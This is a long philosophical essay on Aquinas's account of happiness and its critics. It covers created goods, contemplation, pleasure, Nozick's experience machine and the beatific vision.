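The last article asks whether anything in creation could make a person completely happy. If it succeeds, it makes the others almost unnecessary. The argument has five steps:

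1. Happiness is a complete good, which leaves nothing to desire.
2. The object of the will is the universal good, just as the object of the intellect is universal truth.
3. Only the universal good, therefore, can bring the will to rest.
4. Creatures are good only by participation, which means that they have a limited share of goodness, so the universal good is found in God alone.
5. Only God, therefore, can make a person happy.

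Aquinas answers the objection that finite beings need only a finite good. He says that whatever exists inside a person is finite, including happiness itself, but that what a person knows and loves may be infinite. John Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio*, written a generation later, discusses the same objection using a comparison with eyesight. Suppose that a white object has ten degrees of visibility. A weak eye takes in one degree and a good eye takes in all ten, but both see the same object and differ only in how fully they see it. In the same way, a finite mind could see an infinite God in a finite manner. This shows that the will could have an infinite object, but not that it needs one.

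Alexander Pruss (2010), in *The insatiaty of the will*, worries that the word "universal" changes its meaning during the argument. The will seeks the universal good in that it can want any good a human being can have. God is the universal good in that everything else is good by sharing in his goodness. If these two meanings are different, the argument fails, just as someone's ability to read any book does not mean they need a single book that contains all the others.

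Pruss then tries to repair the argument. We can want every created good we are capable of having, but we can have only a finite number of them at any one time. However many friends a man has, he could still wish for one with a new combination of traits. Committing to one activity also rules out others, and a person who sees this will feel some sorrow at what is lost. Pruss thinks a wonderful conversation can feel complete only because it keeps us from noticing the goods we lack, and he does not think true happiness can depend on not noticing them. If we could possess the source that makes all these goods good, we would not need them one by one. For example, someone who had whatever makes friendship with Albert Einstein valuable would not need Einstein.

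Brandon Dahm, commenting on Pruss's post, thinks Aquinas always meant goodness without qualification by the phrase. He quotes a passage in which Aquinas says that every other nature aims at some particular good, while a rational nature aims at good as such. This reading removes the ambiguity but makes the argument depend more on its second step. We can observe that people want one good thing after another, but it is much harder to observe that in doing so they want goodness itself.

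Augros considers the objection that one good could not replace all the others, since a person with an infinite supply of wine would still want bread. He answers that God contains the perfections of every kind of good, and so is not just an infinite amount of one kind. Listing "candy, money, health, goodness" as four good things would be a mistake, because goodness is not one more item alongside the rest. Augros adds that people stop wanting a thing in one form once they have it in another with all the advantages and none of the drawbacks.

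That seems right about knowledge, since someone who understood geometry perfectly would not miss the textbook. It is less convincing about people. A widow who longs for her husband wants him, and having the source of everything good in him would not obviously amount to having him back. Augros says that the blessed will see one another in seeing God, and more intimately than they did on earth. On that account, she would have her husband himself, not God as a replacement for him.

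### How much of this requires theology?

Wang argues that Aquinas, though thoroughly a theologian, reasons about happiness philosophically, without appealing to revelation. This is plainly true of much of question 2. An atheist can agree that money is a means, that honor is a sign of something else and that a powerful man may be wretched. The scriptural verses in these articles mostly illustrate the arguments and could be left out.

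The article on the body also depends on the claim that the soul can exist without the body. The article on created goods depends on the claims that God exists and that everything else shares in his goodness. Aquinas had argued for all of this in the first part of the *Summa*, so he could rely on it here. A reader who rejected those earlier arguments could still accept that no creature is the complete good, and might conclude that nobody will ever be completely happy.

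Some Thomists think one can also reason in the other direction, from the desire to God's existence. Wang explains that on an Aristotelian view of nature, a desire is a tendency toward whatever would fulfill it, so a natural desire that nothing could fulfill would not be a desire at all. In *Man's Ultimate Purpose and Goal*, the Dominican theologian Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange calls this another proof of God's existence. Its main premise is that natural desires are never in vain, which someone who explains human restlessness by evolution has no reason to accept.

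Duns Scotus wanted arguments that would work on a philosopher who did not share his faith. He had in mind the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who, as Scotus understood him, thought that a created mind could come to rest in the higher mind that produced it, even if that higher mind was not God. Other theologians replied that the soul is made in God's image, or that God creates each soul directly. Scotus rejected both replies because Christians know these things only by faith. He appealed instead to experience, saying that whatever finite good someone shows us, we find that we can desire a greater one. He also held that God would satisfy us because he is the most perfect thing we could know or love, not because he made us.

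### A mixture of goods, or fewer desires

If each external good leaves something out, the natural remedy is to have several. A person might have enough money, good health, loyal friends, interesting work and a clear conscience. Boethius's definition of happiness seems to support this approach.

Boethius himself thought the goods on his list could not be collected in this way. He has Philosophy say that human error separates what is "simple and indivisible by nature". She argues, for example, that something that lacked nothing could not lack power. People who pursue wealth, power and respect separately are therefore trying to divide something that has no parts.

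Aquinas considers the objection that the whole universe of creatures, the largest possible combination of created goods, might make a person happy. He replies that the universe is itself ordered to God and that its goodness is finite. Adding finite goods together gives more goodness, but never unlimited goodness.

This answers the objection only if the will needs goodness without limit, and the arguments for that are weaker than they look. Scotus says that we can always desire something greater, but being able to desire something doesn't make us unhappy without it. Pruss says that a sensitive person would feel sorrow at the goods she had to give up. But a violinist may admire surgeons and know that she would have made a good one, yet feel no loss, because she recognizes the good of surgery without wanting it for herself.

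A Thomist can reply that the violinist is happy, but not completely. If she could also have been a surgeon without her music suffering, she might well have accepted, so her life leaves out something she could have wanted. This reply is fair, but it limits what the argument proves, because a sufficient mix of finite goods may still give someone a life she has no reason to complain about. Aquinas calls this imperfect beatitude and does not dismiss it.

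In *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, the Catholic moral theologian Germain Grisez (2008) argues that our true end is God's kingdom and not God alone. In that kingdom, God and created persons live in communion, and human beings flourish in every human good, including bodily life, friendship, knowledge and skillful work. Grisez also denies that a last end must leave nothing to desire. He argues that asking the saints to pray for us, as Catholics do, makes sense only if saints who already see God still want something. He rejects Aquinas's claim that friends and a risen body add to the "well-being" of perfect beatitude, because nobody can improve what is already perfect.

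Augros replies that wanting something need not mean lacking it. God created the world without needing it, and the saints want others to see God because they love him and are glad to see his goodness spread. This explains the saints' prayers well, but his reply about the body concedes more. He says that the souls of the blessed want their bodies as a wine lover wants a clear palate, which is part of being able to taste the wine. God is still the only object of their happiness, as Aquinas's article on created goods requires, but Augros admits that they are not fully satisfied in their capacity to possess him until the resurrection.

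Grisez supports his view with the story of Miriam, a devout woman who knows that her sister has had an abortion. When their mother asks about it, Miriam lies to protect her relationship with her sister, believing that the lie is a minor sin that will displease God. Aquinas holds that people who commit minor sins still have God as their last end. Grisez argues that Miriam's end in lying cannot be God, since she believes the lie offends him, so she must want her sister's friendship as a separate last end. If people can have two last ends at once, then a last end need not satisfy every desire. Fulvio Di Blasi, in *The Role of God in the New Natural Law Theory*, answers that Grisez misunderstands what an ultimate end is. Miriam's case at least shows that ordinary, half-hearted wrongdoing is hard to fit into a theory on which people do everything for the sake of one complete good.

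Another way to do without an infinite good is to want less, as Terence advised. This would suit someone who found that the available mixture of goods fell a little short. Aquinas cannot accept it as a route to complete happiness, because he thinks the range of the will is part of human nature and we cannot choose to narrow it. Wang cites curiosity as evidence, since people keep asking for deeper explanations all their lives. On this view, someone who trains himself to stop asking still lacks something but no longer notices it.

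Grisez thinks that people can knowingly settle for less than complete fulfillment. Augros finds this close to a contradiction, because it means being satisfied with not being satisfied. But Aquinas describes something very similar. He held that infants who die unbaptized never see God and yet are not sad, because they do not know that happiness consists in seeing him. Grisez points out that, according to Aquinas, these souls know that God exists, and anyone who knows this naturally wants to know what God is. So they must have a desire that will never be satisfied, yet they are at peace. Aquinas could say that they are content without being completely happy, but that would mean a person can be content with an unsatisfied desire for God.

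## Happiness as activity and the place of pleasure

Aquinas, building on Aristotle, thought happiness was an activity, something a person does, and that pleasure follows from it. He also believed that the souls of unbaptized infants can be content while a desire for God goes unsatisfied. If so, happiness must be something other than contentment.

### The function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle admits that calling happiness the highest good is a platitude until someone explains what happiness is. He suggests explaining it by finding out what human beings characteristically do, since a flute player's good, as a flute player, lies in playing well. Carpenters and tanners have a function, as do eyes, hands and feet, and he thinks it would be odd if human beings as such had none.

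To identify this work, Aristotle sets aside feeding and growth, which people share with plants, and perception, which they share with animals such as horses and oxen. What remains is a life of reason. A good lyre player does the same thing as any other lyre player but does it well, and doing a thing well takes the virtue, or excellence, that belongs to it. Aristotle concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, or with the best and most complete virtue if there are several. He adds that this good takes a whole life, since one swallow does not make a summer.

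Carpenters have a function because other people want tables, and eyes have one because they serve the body, but human beings do not obviously have a function in either way. Aristotle can reply that he means only the characteristic activity of a kind of living thing, which need not serve anything else. It is harder for him to show that being a good human being is good for the person who is one, since an excellent guard dog may have a wretched life. Part of his answer is that people with good characters enjoy acting well, so their lives do not need pleasure added from outside. He also grants that enough misfortune can badly damage anyone's happiness.

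Aristotle argues that happiness lies in using virtue, not just having it. Someone could have every virtue and sleep through life, and nobody would call that person happy except to defend a theory. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crowns go to people who compete rather than to the strongest and best-looking people present.

### Why a power has to be used

In question 3 of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas reaches the same conclusion by a more general argument. Happiness, considered as something in the happy person, is that person's final perfection. A thing is perfect to the extent that it is actual, and an unused power is incomplete. Happiness must therefore be an operation, his word for an activity that exercises a power.

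Aristotle used the term "second act" for the fullest stage of an ability, when someone is using it. For example, a baby can learn French, and a woman sitting silently on a train may already know it, but she reaches second act only when she speaks it to the passenger beside her.

Aquinas distinguishes activities that change something outside the agent, such as burning and cutting, from those that remain in the person, such as understanding, sensing and willing. The first kind perfects the thing changed, while the second perfects the person, and only the second could be happiness. A carpenter's sawing improves the wood, so on this view any happiness the carpenter finds at work lies in the thought and care behind the sawing. Aquinas also denies that happiness could be sensation, since the senses cannot reach God, although he says that understanding on earth depends on the senses.

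Boethius had called happiness a state, which seems to conflict with calling it an activity. Aquinas answers that Boethius was describing the condition of a happy person, while Aristotle explained what puts someone in it. Another objection is that activities stop, and it would be strange if people lost their happiness every night when they fell asleep. Aquinas partly agrees. He thinks interruption is one reason nobody is perfectly happy on earth, and that people share in happiness more fully as their activity becomes more continuous and unified. But someone who can easily return to contemplation, and who sleeps in order to do so, is in a sense still engaged in it.

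Aquinas's argument shows at most that happiness is some activity. A man who practices insulting people also brings an ability to completion, so Aquinas still has to say which activities count as happiness.

### Contemplation and action

Aquinas ranks contemplation first, by which he means considering a truth for its own sake, including a truth one already knows. Contemplation is therefore more like going back over a proof one has understood than like doing research. Aristotle thought that people who have knowledge spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still seeking it.

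Aquinas's main reason for placing happiness more in contemplation than in action is that the best activity uses the highest power on its highest object. The highest power is the intellect and the highest object is God, whom people can know but cannot bring about. He also says that we seek contemplation for its own sake, whereas we think about practical matters in order to act, and act for some further end. Finally, he says that contemplation makes people like God and the angels, while other animals have some imperfect share in the active life.

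The comparison with God and the angels is in tension with the function argument, in which Aristotle looked for something peculiar to human beings. Aristotle saw this difficulty. He says that a life of contemplation would be too high for a human being, who can live it only through something divine within, but then says that this divine part is what each of us most truly is. He argues that the gods contemplate, since nothing else suits them. It would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits, and nobody supposes that they sleep all the time.

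Aquinas ranks contemplation above practical activity, but the claim that it serves no further purpose is not enough to justify that ranking. A nurse who comforts a frightened patient wants the patient to feel better, and may also think that comforting people is worth doing in itself. Aristotle counts virtuous actions among the things people choose for their own sake. An activity does not become worse because it also does some good, so the ranking depends mostly on the claim that there is a God to know.

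Aquinas says that perfect beatitude consists entirely in contemplation, while the imperfect beatitude possible on earth consists first in contemplation and secondarily in practical reason, which directs our actions and feelings. He gives the active life a smaller share of happiness because it is busy with many things. The active life also depends more on external things. Aristotle notes that a generous man needs money and a just man needs people to treat justly, while a philosopher can think alone, though perhaps better with colleagues. But philosophers are human beings who live among others, so they too choose to act virtuously.

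### Is the ranking elitist?

Critics object that this makes happiness available only to monks and professors. Aristotle supports their objection when he says that happiness depends on leisure, denies that slaves share in it, and calls the philosopher the happiest of men. Aquinas says in *Of Delight Or Pleasure Considered In Itself*, another question of the *Summa*, that most people cannot attain spiritual pleasures and therefore turn to bodily ones.

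Aquinas's remark is harsh, but it concerns virtue, not education. He says that spiritual pleasures belong to the virtuous, a group that could include a farmer and exclude a professor. In a sermon on the Apostles' Creed, he said that an old woman with faith knows more about God than any philosopher before Christ could discover. Aristotle, too, is sometimes more generous. He thinks happiness can be widely shared, because anyone whose capacity for virtue is intact can win it through study and care. He also thinks people of moderate means act well at least as often as rulers do.

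Stenberg argues that for Aquinas the work of a nurse, a parent, a plumber or a landscaper can contribute to happiness on earth. Later in the *Summa*, Aquinas also grants that the needs of the moment can make the active life the better choice. For example, a father with a sick child should stay at the bedside rather than leave to study theology.

These replies show that ordinary people can be happy, but the ranking remains. If a nurse and an astronomer are equally virtuous and enjoy their work equally, the astronomer still seems to be happier on Aquinas's theory, at least if the nurse never prays. The theory has more trouble with people whose severe intellectual disabilities prevent them from contemplating or deliberating. Aristotle excludes from happiness people he describes as "maimed" in their capacity for virtue, and Aquinas's account of earthly happiness relies so heavily on the intellect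 that it has little to offer people with such disabilities either.

### How delight arises

Aquinas explains delight in three stages. A person gets a good that suits her, she knows that she has it, and her desire comes to rest in it. If a student passes an exam on Monday but finds out on Friday, she has the good all week, but her delight begins on Friday. In *Of the Causes of Pleasure*, Aquinas argues that both getting a good and knowing that one has it are activities, so every pleasure follows from an activity. Even wealth pleases its owner only as something to use. The activity can also be the good itself, as when someone enjoys a walk for its own sake.

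According to Aquinas, animals feel delight and stones do not, because a stone that reaches its natural place doesn't perceive that it has arrived. He reserves the word "joy" for delight that follows reason, so a man who has resolved to give up smoking may feel delight in a cigarette without rejoicing in it.

The account also explains why pleasures fade. In Book X of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that a new thing stimulates the mind, but the mind then relaxes and the pleasure dulls. Aquinas adds that activity beyond our strength becomes tiring, and that what suits us changes, as a fire is welcome in winter but not in summer. We can also take in some things only piece by piece. Augustine observed that nobody wants a speaker's syllables to stand still, because then we would never hear the whole sentence. A being that never changed and could see everything at once would not need variety.

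Aquinas considers the pleasures of the mind greater than those of the body, though he admits that bodily pleasures are more intense for us because we know their objects better, they stir the body, and they often relieve pain. As evidence, he says that people give up even the greatest bodily pleasures to keep their honor, and that anyone would rather lose their sight than their reason. These examples show that people value honor and reason highly, but not that they get more pleasure from them.

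### Necessary, but not the essence

In question 4 of the *Summa*'s treatment of happiness, Aquinas distinguishes four ways in which one thing may require another. Knowledge requires teaching as a preparation, a living body requires a soul to complete it, an undertaking may require friends as outside help, and fire requires heat as something that always accompanies it. Happiness requires delight in this last way, so delight always accompanies happiness but is not happiness itself.

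Aquinas returns to the example of the miser, who gets money by taking hold of it, not by wanting it or delighting in it. His delight comes once he has it. Aquinas uses the same reasoning to argue that people attain God by an act of the intellect and not of the will, which is a more disputed conclusion.

Aristotle compared pleasure to the bloom on young people because it completes an activity without being one of its working parts. He left open whether we want pleasure for the sake of living or life for the sake of pleasure. Aquinas thinks the question can be settled by considering why the will comes to rest in an activity. It does so because the activity is good, so the activity must be a greater good than the pleasure. Elsewhere he argues that if the main purpose of nature were to satisfy our desires, we would not have been given desires at all. In his view, animals eat for pleasure, but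 God attached pleasure to eating so that they would eat.

An evolutionary biologist could explain eating in much the same way without mentioning God. But the origin of a pleasure doesn't settle what makes a meal worth having for the person who eats it. A hedonist can accept that pleasure evolved to keep animals alive and still hold that pleasure is the only part of the process good for anyone.

Aquinas holds that enjoying an activity makes people more attentive and persistent, while an unrelated pleasure distracts them, as the smell of dinner distracts a reader. He even says that one pleasure, the enjoyment of God, can in a sense count as the greatest human good.

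That passage fits Stenberg's hybrid reading, on which enjoyment is part of happiness. Stenberg imagines a woman who visits the Louvre and enjoys nothing about it, and says that she is not happy during the visit. Readers who treat delight as only a result of happiness can agree, but they have to explain why differently. If delight follows whenever someone knowingly has a suitable good, they must say that she isn't really taking in the paintings, or that something such as tiredness or grief prevents the delight. This is plausible for a bored tourist, but less so for an expert who studies every canvas closely during a long depression. The hybrid reading explains the expert's case more simply.

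### Good and bad pleasures

If pleasure is rest in a good, whether it is good or bad depends on what a person is resting in. In question 34, Aquinas rejects both the view he attributes to the Stoics, that all pleasures are bad, and the Epicurean view that all are good. He holds that pleasure in an action is good or bad depending on whether the action is. He reasons that a desire to do wrong is already bad, and that the pleasure of doing wrong is even closer to the act than the desire is. He also thinks it unwise to preach against all pleasure, because nobody can live without some, and listeners who see the preacher taking pleasure in something will follow his example instead of his advice.

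Aquinas thinks the Epicureans confused what is good in itself with what is good for a particular person in a particular condition. A leper, he says, may sometimes benefit from eating things that are poisonous to others. People can also judge something suitable when it is not. Their delight in it is real, but Aquinas calls it only an apparent good.

What people enjoy therefore reveals their character. Aquinas means the pleasure of the will, since good and bad people alike enjoy their food. A hedonist will reply that a bully's pleasure is good for the bully and bad only because the victim suffers. Aquinas could point to a bully who only imagines he has hurt someone. Nobody suffers, yet most people would not think his pleasure made his life any better. Hedonists can say that we disapprove of the man and mistake our disapproval for a judgment about his welfare.

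### Two people who answer 8

Ruth and Daniel both put themselves on step 8 of the Cantril ladder, and both give a close friend and the study of local history as their reasons. Ruth has a loyal friend and studies genuine old letters. Daniel's friend despises him and spends time with him only to sell him letters that the friend has forged.

The score accurately records that Ruth and Daniel each judge their life close to the best they can imagine, but not whether their reasons are true or what they are actually doing. Ruth is learning about the past with someone who cares for her. Daniel delights in a friendship and a body of knowledge that he doesn't have, so on Aquinas's account much of his delight rests in an apparent good.

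But Daniel does read closely, reason about what he reads, and treat his false friend with real generosity, so Aquinas can allow him some share of happiness, though a smaller one than he believes he has. This seems right, but it gives us no way to work out how much of the 8 Daniel has earned.

A survey researcher can answer that the question asked for Daniel's own judgment, which he reported correctly. Mistakes like his will barely change the average of a large sample unless many people make them. Philosophers who identify well-being with life satisfaction need a stronger reply, since they claim that Daniel's judgment determines how well he is doing. They can count only satisfaction that would survive learning the facts, which Daniel's probably would not. His own judgment would still determine his well-being, but only if it held up once he knew the truth.

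The two accounts still differ if Daniel learns everything and says that he likes the company and the letters anyway. The satisfaction theorist has to accept his rating of 8, while Aquinas would say that Daniel has settled for an imitation of friendship.

A hedonist would say that Daniel is doing as well as Ruth so long as he feels as good as she does, and that his real trouble is the risk of discovering the fraud. That risk explains much of our pity for him, because it is hard to picture Daniel without picturing the day he finds out.

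### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine removes that risk, because people floating in its tank do not know they are there. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) lets them choose their experiences in advance from a library that businesses have compiled by studying many other lives. *The Experience Machine*, a page on Notre Dame's God and the Good Life course site, presents the case as a test of Jeremy Bentham's view that pleasure is "the only good".

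According to a *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, Nozick then supplements the experience machine with a transformation machine, which would make us whatever sort of person we wished to be, and a result machine, which would produce the right effects in the world. He thinks we would still refuse, because we want to live our own lives "in contact with reality".

Aquinas can explain what is missing even from the result machine. If a war ends and a woman in the tank believes she negotiated the peace, the good result is real but the activity isn't hers. His theory also suggests that the machine would take away friendship, which needs another person, and courage, which needs some danger to face, but could leave understanding, which remains within the person who understands. She can grasp a geometry proof in the tank as well as anyone outside, provided that she does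 the thinking herself and the machine doesn't merely supply a feeling of insight.

Hedonists have disputed that our refusal to enter the experience machine shows that well-being is more than pleasure. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) argues that people do not always want what would be best for their well-being, since getting what they want can make them miserable or make no difference to anyone. People who refuse the machine might therefore be mistaken about their own good. Aquinas would have little reason to object to the general point, because he also thinks that people misjudge what would make them happy.

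Other critics doubt that people refuse because they prefer reality. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports studies of the reverse case, in which people must decide whether to leave a machine they are already in, and most would stay. It quotes the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi, who concludes that familiarity seems to matter more to people than reality does. On this view, people refuse Nozick's offer largely because of status quo bias, a reluctance to give up the life they know.

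This result weakens the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism but does little to support hedonism itself. People who stay in the machine because it is familiar are not choosing pleasure over reality. They may also be loyal to people they have loved there, even after learning that those people are unreal. Philosophers also disagree about what Nozick was arguing. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares his four paragraphs to a Rorschach test, in which different readers find different arguments.

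Aquinas's case depends on his claim that delight is always delight in some good, so that the good must come first, and not on how people would answer Nozick. A hedonist will deny that claim and offer a warm bath as a pleasure that just feels nice. Aquinas would say that warmth suits a cold body and that the bather enjoys having it. The hedonist can ask what "suits" means here, if not that it feels nice. Aquinas has a good answer for food, because what nourishes a body can differ from what tastes pleasant, but he has less to say about the bath.

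Hedonists also face a puzzle about duration. Kraut (2024) discusses an imaginary oyster that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. According to what he calls "McTaggart's thesis", if the oyster lives long enough, perhaps thousands of years, it will have more well-being than the best human life of normal length. A hedonist who adds up pleasure over time must accept this. Aquinas need not, because he thinks that animals without reason have no share in happiness, however long they live. A hedonist may answer that nobody can really imagine a pleasure lasting thousands of years, and that our reaction to the oyster is no more reliable than our reaction to the tank.

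## Perfect beatitude: seeing and being united with God

If happiness is an activity and contemplation is its highest form, people should be happiest when they contemplate God. On earth they can do so only indirectly, by reasoning from the world to its cause or by trusting what God has revealed. Aquinas thought neither was enough for perfect beatitude, which he placed in the beatific vision, in which people in heaven know God's essence directly. "Vision" is a metaphor here, because God has no body to see. In *Integrating the Various Human Dimensions into the Vision of God in Heaven*, Vial (2025) compares it to the "see" in "I see that you have understood", which means grasping something at once, without working it out.

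### From an eclipse to the first cause

Aquinas gives his main argument in question 3 of the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*. People are not perfectly happy while they still have something to seek, and the intellect seeks to know what things are. A man who sees an eclipse realizes that something must have caused it, and he keeps inquiring until he knows what the cause is. In the same way, someone who knows that the world has a first cause, but not what that cause is, still has something to find out. Perfect happiness therefore requires knowing the essence of God, the first cause.

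Aquinas also explains why knowing anything less than God cannot make us perfectly happy. The sciences start from what we perceive, so they can teach us only what can be learned from perceptible things. Knowing the angels would be better, and he says it would bring a kind of imperfect happiness. But angels, like all creatures, only share in being and truth, and he thinks the intellect is made for truth itself, which is God.

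The eclipse is a good example of curiosity, but an astronomer who learns that the moon has blocked the sun may be satisfied with that answer, and many people never ask about a first cause. Aquinas can reply that they would want to know if they thought about it, but his argument still works only for someone who accepts that there is a first cause. A person who thinks that explanations end in a brute fact has no further essence to wonder about. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what follows if God exists, since a mind that knew God existed and had no questions left would have to know what God is. Whether human nature by itself demands such knowledge is a separate dispute.

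### How a mind could know God directly

In *How We Know God*, question 12 of the first part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that seeing requires a power to see and the presence of the thing seen in the one who sees it. When a woman looks at a stone, a likeness of the stone enters her eye, not the stone itself. Understanding takes longer because, as Van Dyke (2014) explains in *Aquinas's Shiny Happy People*, Aquinas thinks people form mental images from many sense experiences and then draw from those images a general concept, such as that of a stone.

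Aquinas gives three reasons why no concept, or any other created likeness, could make God's essence known. First, a lower thing cannot represent a higher one, so an image of a body cannot make known what a spirit is. Second, God's essence is identical with his existence, which is true of nothing he has created, including concepts. Third, every concept is limited to something in particular, such as wisdom or power, while God contains all perfections without limit.

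Aquinas concludes that in the beatific vision God's essence takes the place of a concept, so God is both what the blessed know and the means by which they know him. Aquinas contrasts knowing a man from a picture with knowing the man himself. The comparison is imperfect because even when we meet someone, we depend on a likeness in our eyes.

Vial holds that the person who knows God remains distinct from God even in this union. He cites the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where Aquinas writes that God and the created mind are united "not in being, but only in understanding".

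The mind also needs strengthening to see God. Aquinas compares every created mind to a bat, which cannot look at the sun because the sun is too bright for it. God therefore gives the blessed an added power of understanding, which theologians call the light of glory. It is a gift of grace that no creature could have by nature. One objection is that people who see God by means of a created light do not see him directly. Aquinas replies that the light makes the mind able to see God himself, not a reflection of him as in a mirror.

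According to Aquinas, an eye could never receive such help because it can perceive only bodies. But the intellect can already consider a nature apart from the particular thing that has it, as when we think about roundness without thinking about a particular plate. He takes this as a sign that God could raise the intellect higher still.

Duns Scotus, who disagreed with Aquinas about much else, also insisted that the blessed know God directly. In *On the Beatific Vision*, he points out that we can have abstract knowledge of a thing whether or not it exists. If abstract knowledge were enough for beatitude, something that did not exist could make us happy, which he considers impossible. On this view, Nozick's experience machine could give someone every true thought about God without giving them beatitude.

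Aquinas reaches his account mostly by elimination. He argues that no concept is adequate for seeing God, which leaves only God's essence. He says less about how an essence can take the place of a concept, so a reader may accept that nothing else would be adequate and still doubt that an essence can do this.

### Seeing without comprehending

The blessed see God but do not comprehend him, because to comprehend something is to know it as perfectly as anyone could. Aquinas illustrates this with the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A man who believes it because experts say so knows the whole theorem, but not as well as someone who can prove it. In the same way, the blessed see the whole of God, who has no parts, but less perfectly than God knows himself. God is infinitely knowable, and a created mind can receive only a finite amount of the light of glory.

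The blessed therefore do not know everything. Aquinas thinks that people who see God more perfectly see more of what he has made or could make, just as an intelligent student who hears a principle immediately sees many conclusions that a slower one needs explained one by one. Only God sees it all. Aquinas thinks the blessed still have their natural desire to know satisfied, because the mind naturally wants to know the kinds of things there are and their natures, which all the blessed see in God. Knowing every individual's thoughts and actions is not part of the mind's perfection. Ruth, who put herself on step 8 partly because of her old letters, could object that she most wants to know about individuals. Aquinas would answer with Augustine, who told God that anyone who knows him is happy even without knowing anything else.

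### Why greater charity brings fuller sight

Aquinas holds that all the blessed see the same God, but some see him more perfectly than others. How perfectly they see him depends on their charity, the love of God that grace makes possible, and not on their natural intelligence. People with more charity receive more of the light of glory, which gives them the power to see God. Those who love more also desire more, and desire prepares a person to receive what they desire.

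Earthly contemplation seemed to favor the astronomer over the nurse. In heaven, a nurse would see God better than a theologian who loved him less. This partly answers the charge of elitism, though only for the next life.

It seems odd that perfect happiness should come in degrees, since anyone who sees God less clearly than someone else apparently lacks something. Thérèse of Lisieux, a nineteenth-century French nun, worried about this as a child. In *Story of a Soul*, she recalls that her sister filled a tumbler and a thimble with water and asked which was fuller, to show her that both were full. This answer works as long as those with less do not want more. In Dante's *Paradiso*, Piccarda, who has one of the lowest places in heaven, says she does not want a higher one because wanting it would set her against God's will. Aquinas's account depends on the blessed feeling as she does, which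 is reasonable to expect if they love God more than their own rank.

### What the body and friends add

Happiness on earth needs a body, because thinking on earth relies on mental images that come from the senses. Since no image could show God's essence, Aquinas concludes that a soul can see God without a body. He says the body contributes to the "well-being" of perfect happiness but not to its essence, much as beauty and a quick mind improve a person who would still be human without them. After the resurrection, happiness overflows from the soul into the body. He says this increases happiness in extent but not in intensity.

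*Keeping the Vision*, a study of how souls can be happy without bodies, discusses Aquinas's earlier view that happiness would also become more intense when the soul regained its body. That view gave the body more to contribute, but made it harder to call the soul's happiness without the body perfect. Aquinas never fully abandoned it. In the same article of the *Summa*, he says that a soul acts more perfectly when its nature is more complete, which suggests that a soul with its body would see God better.

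After Aquinas's death, the question of when souls see God caused a crisis. In 1331 Pope John XXII began preaching that the souls of the saints would not see God's essence until the last judgment. Geréby (2018), in *A Supremely Idle Question*, describes the debate that followed as "extremely intensive", though it was about when souls receive the vision, not what it is. John withdrew his view on his deathbed, and in 1336 his successor, Benedict XII, declared that souls with nothing left to purify see God before the resurrection. Aquinas had held the same view, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark, in a commentary on First Corinthians, that "I am not my soul". If Ruth's soul sees God before Ruth has a body again, it is not clear that Ruth herself sees God. Aquinas replies that happiness belongs to a person through the intellect, which survives death, but this does not fully explain whose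 happiness it is.

For Aquinas, perfect beatitude requires no external goods. He reads the Bible's promises of food, wealth and a kingdom as metaphors for delight, God's sufficiency and union with God, respectively.

Friends are a harder case. Aquinas says that a happy person on earth needs friends to do good to, to enjoy seeing do good, and to get help from. In heaven friends add to the well-being of happiness, as the body does, but a single soul alone with God would be happy. If others are present, love for them follows from love for God. Aquinas has a reason to want this conclusion, since he believes that some people never reach heaven, and the blessed may have loved them. But a widow will not be comforted to learn that she could be perfectly happy without her husband. Aquinas would say that she feels this way only because she has not seen God, which is a claim nobody on earth can test.

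### Does union lie in knowledge or in love?

Aquinas places the essence of this union in the intellect. The blessed reach God by knowing him, not by an act of the will, just as a miser does not get money by wanting it or delighting in it.

Scotus and his Franciscan followers put love first. They meant charity, the love of God for his own sake, rather than the desire for God as a benefit to oneself. The Jesuit philosopher Suárez collected their arguments some three centuries later in *De fine hominis*. Some of these arguments appeal to authority. Paul calls charity greater than faith and hope, and tradition ranks the seraphim, angels known for love, above the cherubim, known for knowledge. Scotus also argued that the better of two things is the one whose opposite is worse. Hating God is worse than being mistaken about him, so loving God must be better than knowing him.

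The Franciscans also used the example of money against Aquinas. A man who loves money does not come to possess it by seeing it. If seeing something is not the same as having it, they argued, then people must attain God through the union of friendship, which is an act of love.

The example works against both sides, because money is something to own and God is not. Friendship is a better comparison. Someone may love a brother on another continent, but love alone does not make him present. A stranger sitting across from the brother on a train may see every detail of his face without being close to him. It seems that people need to both know and love each other to be united.

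Both sides came close to saying this. As Vial shows, Aquinas thought it better to love what is above us than to know it, "especially in this state of life", because knowledge brings a thing down to the level of our minds while love goes out to the thing itself. This reason no longer applies in heaven, where the blessed know God through his own essence. Aquinas also held that eternal life requires love and joy as well as vision. Scotus did not think strength of love was enough. Buch (2023), in *Relacionalidad y trascendencia de la libertad en el pensamiento de Duns Escoto*, reports his argument that, if the object made no difference to an act of love, a person could be as happy loving a fly as loving God, and might even be happier if they loved the fly more intensely.

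The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Franciscan Theology* gives another reason for ranking the will higher, which is that nobody can completely understand God. But this does not favor love, because Aquinas thought no creature could love God as much as God deserves either.

The larger disagreement is about freedom. Aquinas says that people who see goodness itself cannot help loving everything else in relation to it, so they can never turn away from it. As Buch explains, Scotus denied that anything compels a created will, even the object that would perfect it. He therefore had to add that God keeps the blessed faithful. Augustine had insisted that their happiness must be secure, and Aquinas explains this security more simply. Scotus's version makes their love more like the love of friends, who could have refused it.

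### Deification and endless progress

Eastern Christians usually describe union with God as deification. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, wrote that God became human so that humans might become god. He meant that humans share by grace in the life God has by nature, not that they become additional gods. Aquinas could agree, since he says that the light of glory makes the blessed "godlike" and, in his commentary on Second Corinthians, that those who see God perfectly are perfectly transformed into him. Eastern writers tend to start from the transformation of the whole person, including the body, while Aquinas starts from the intellect.

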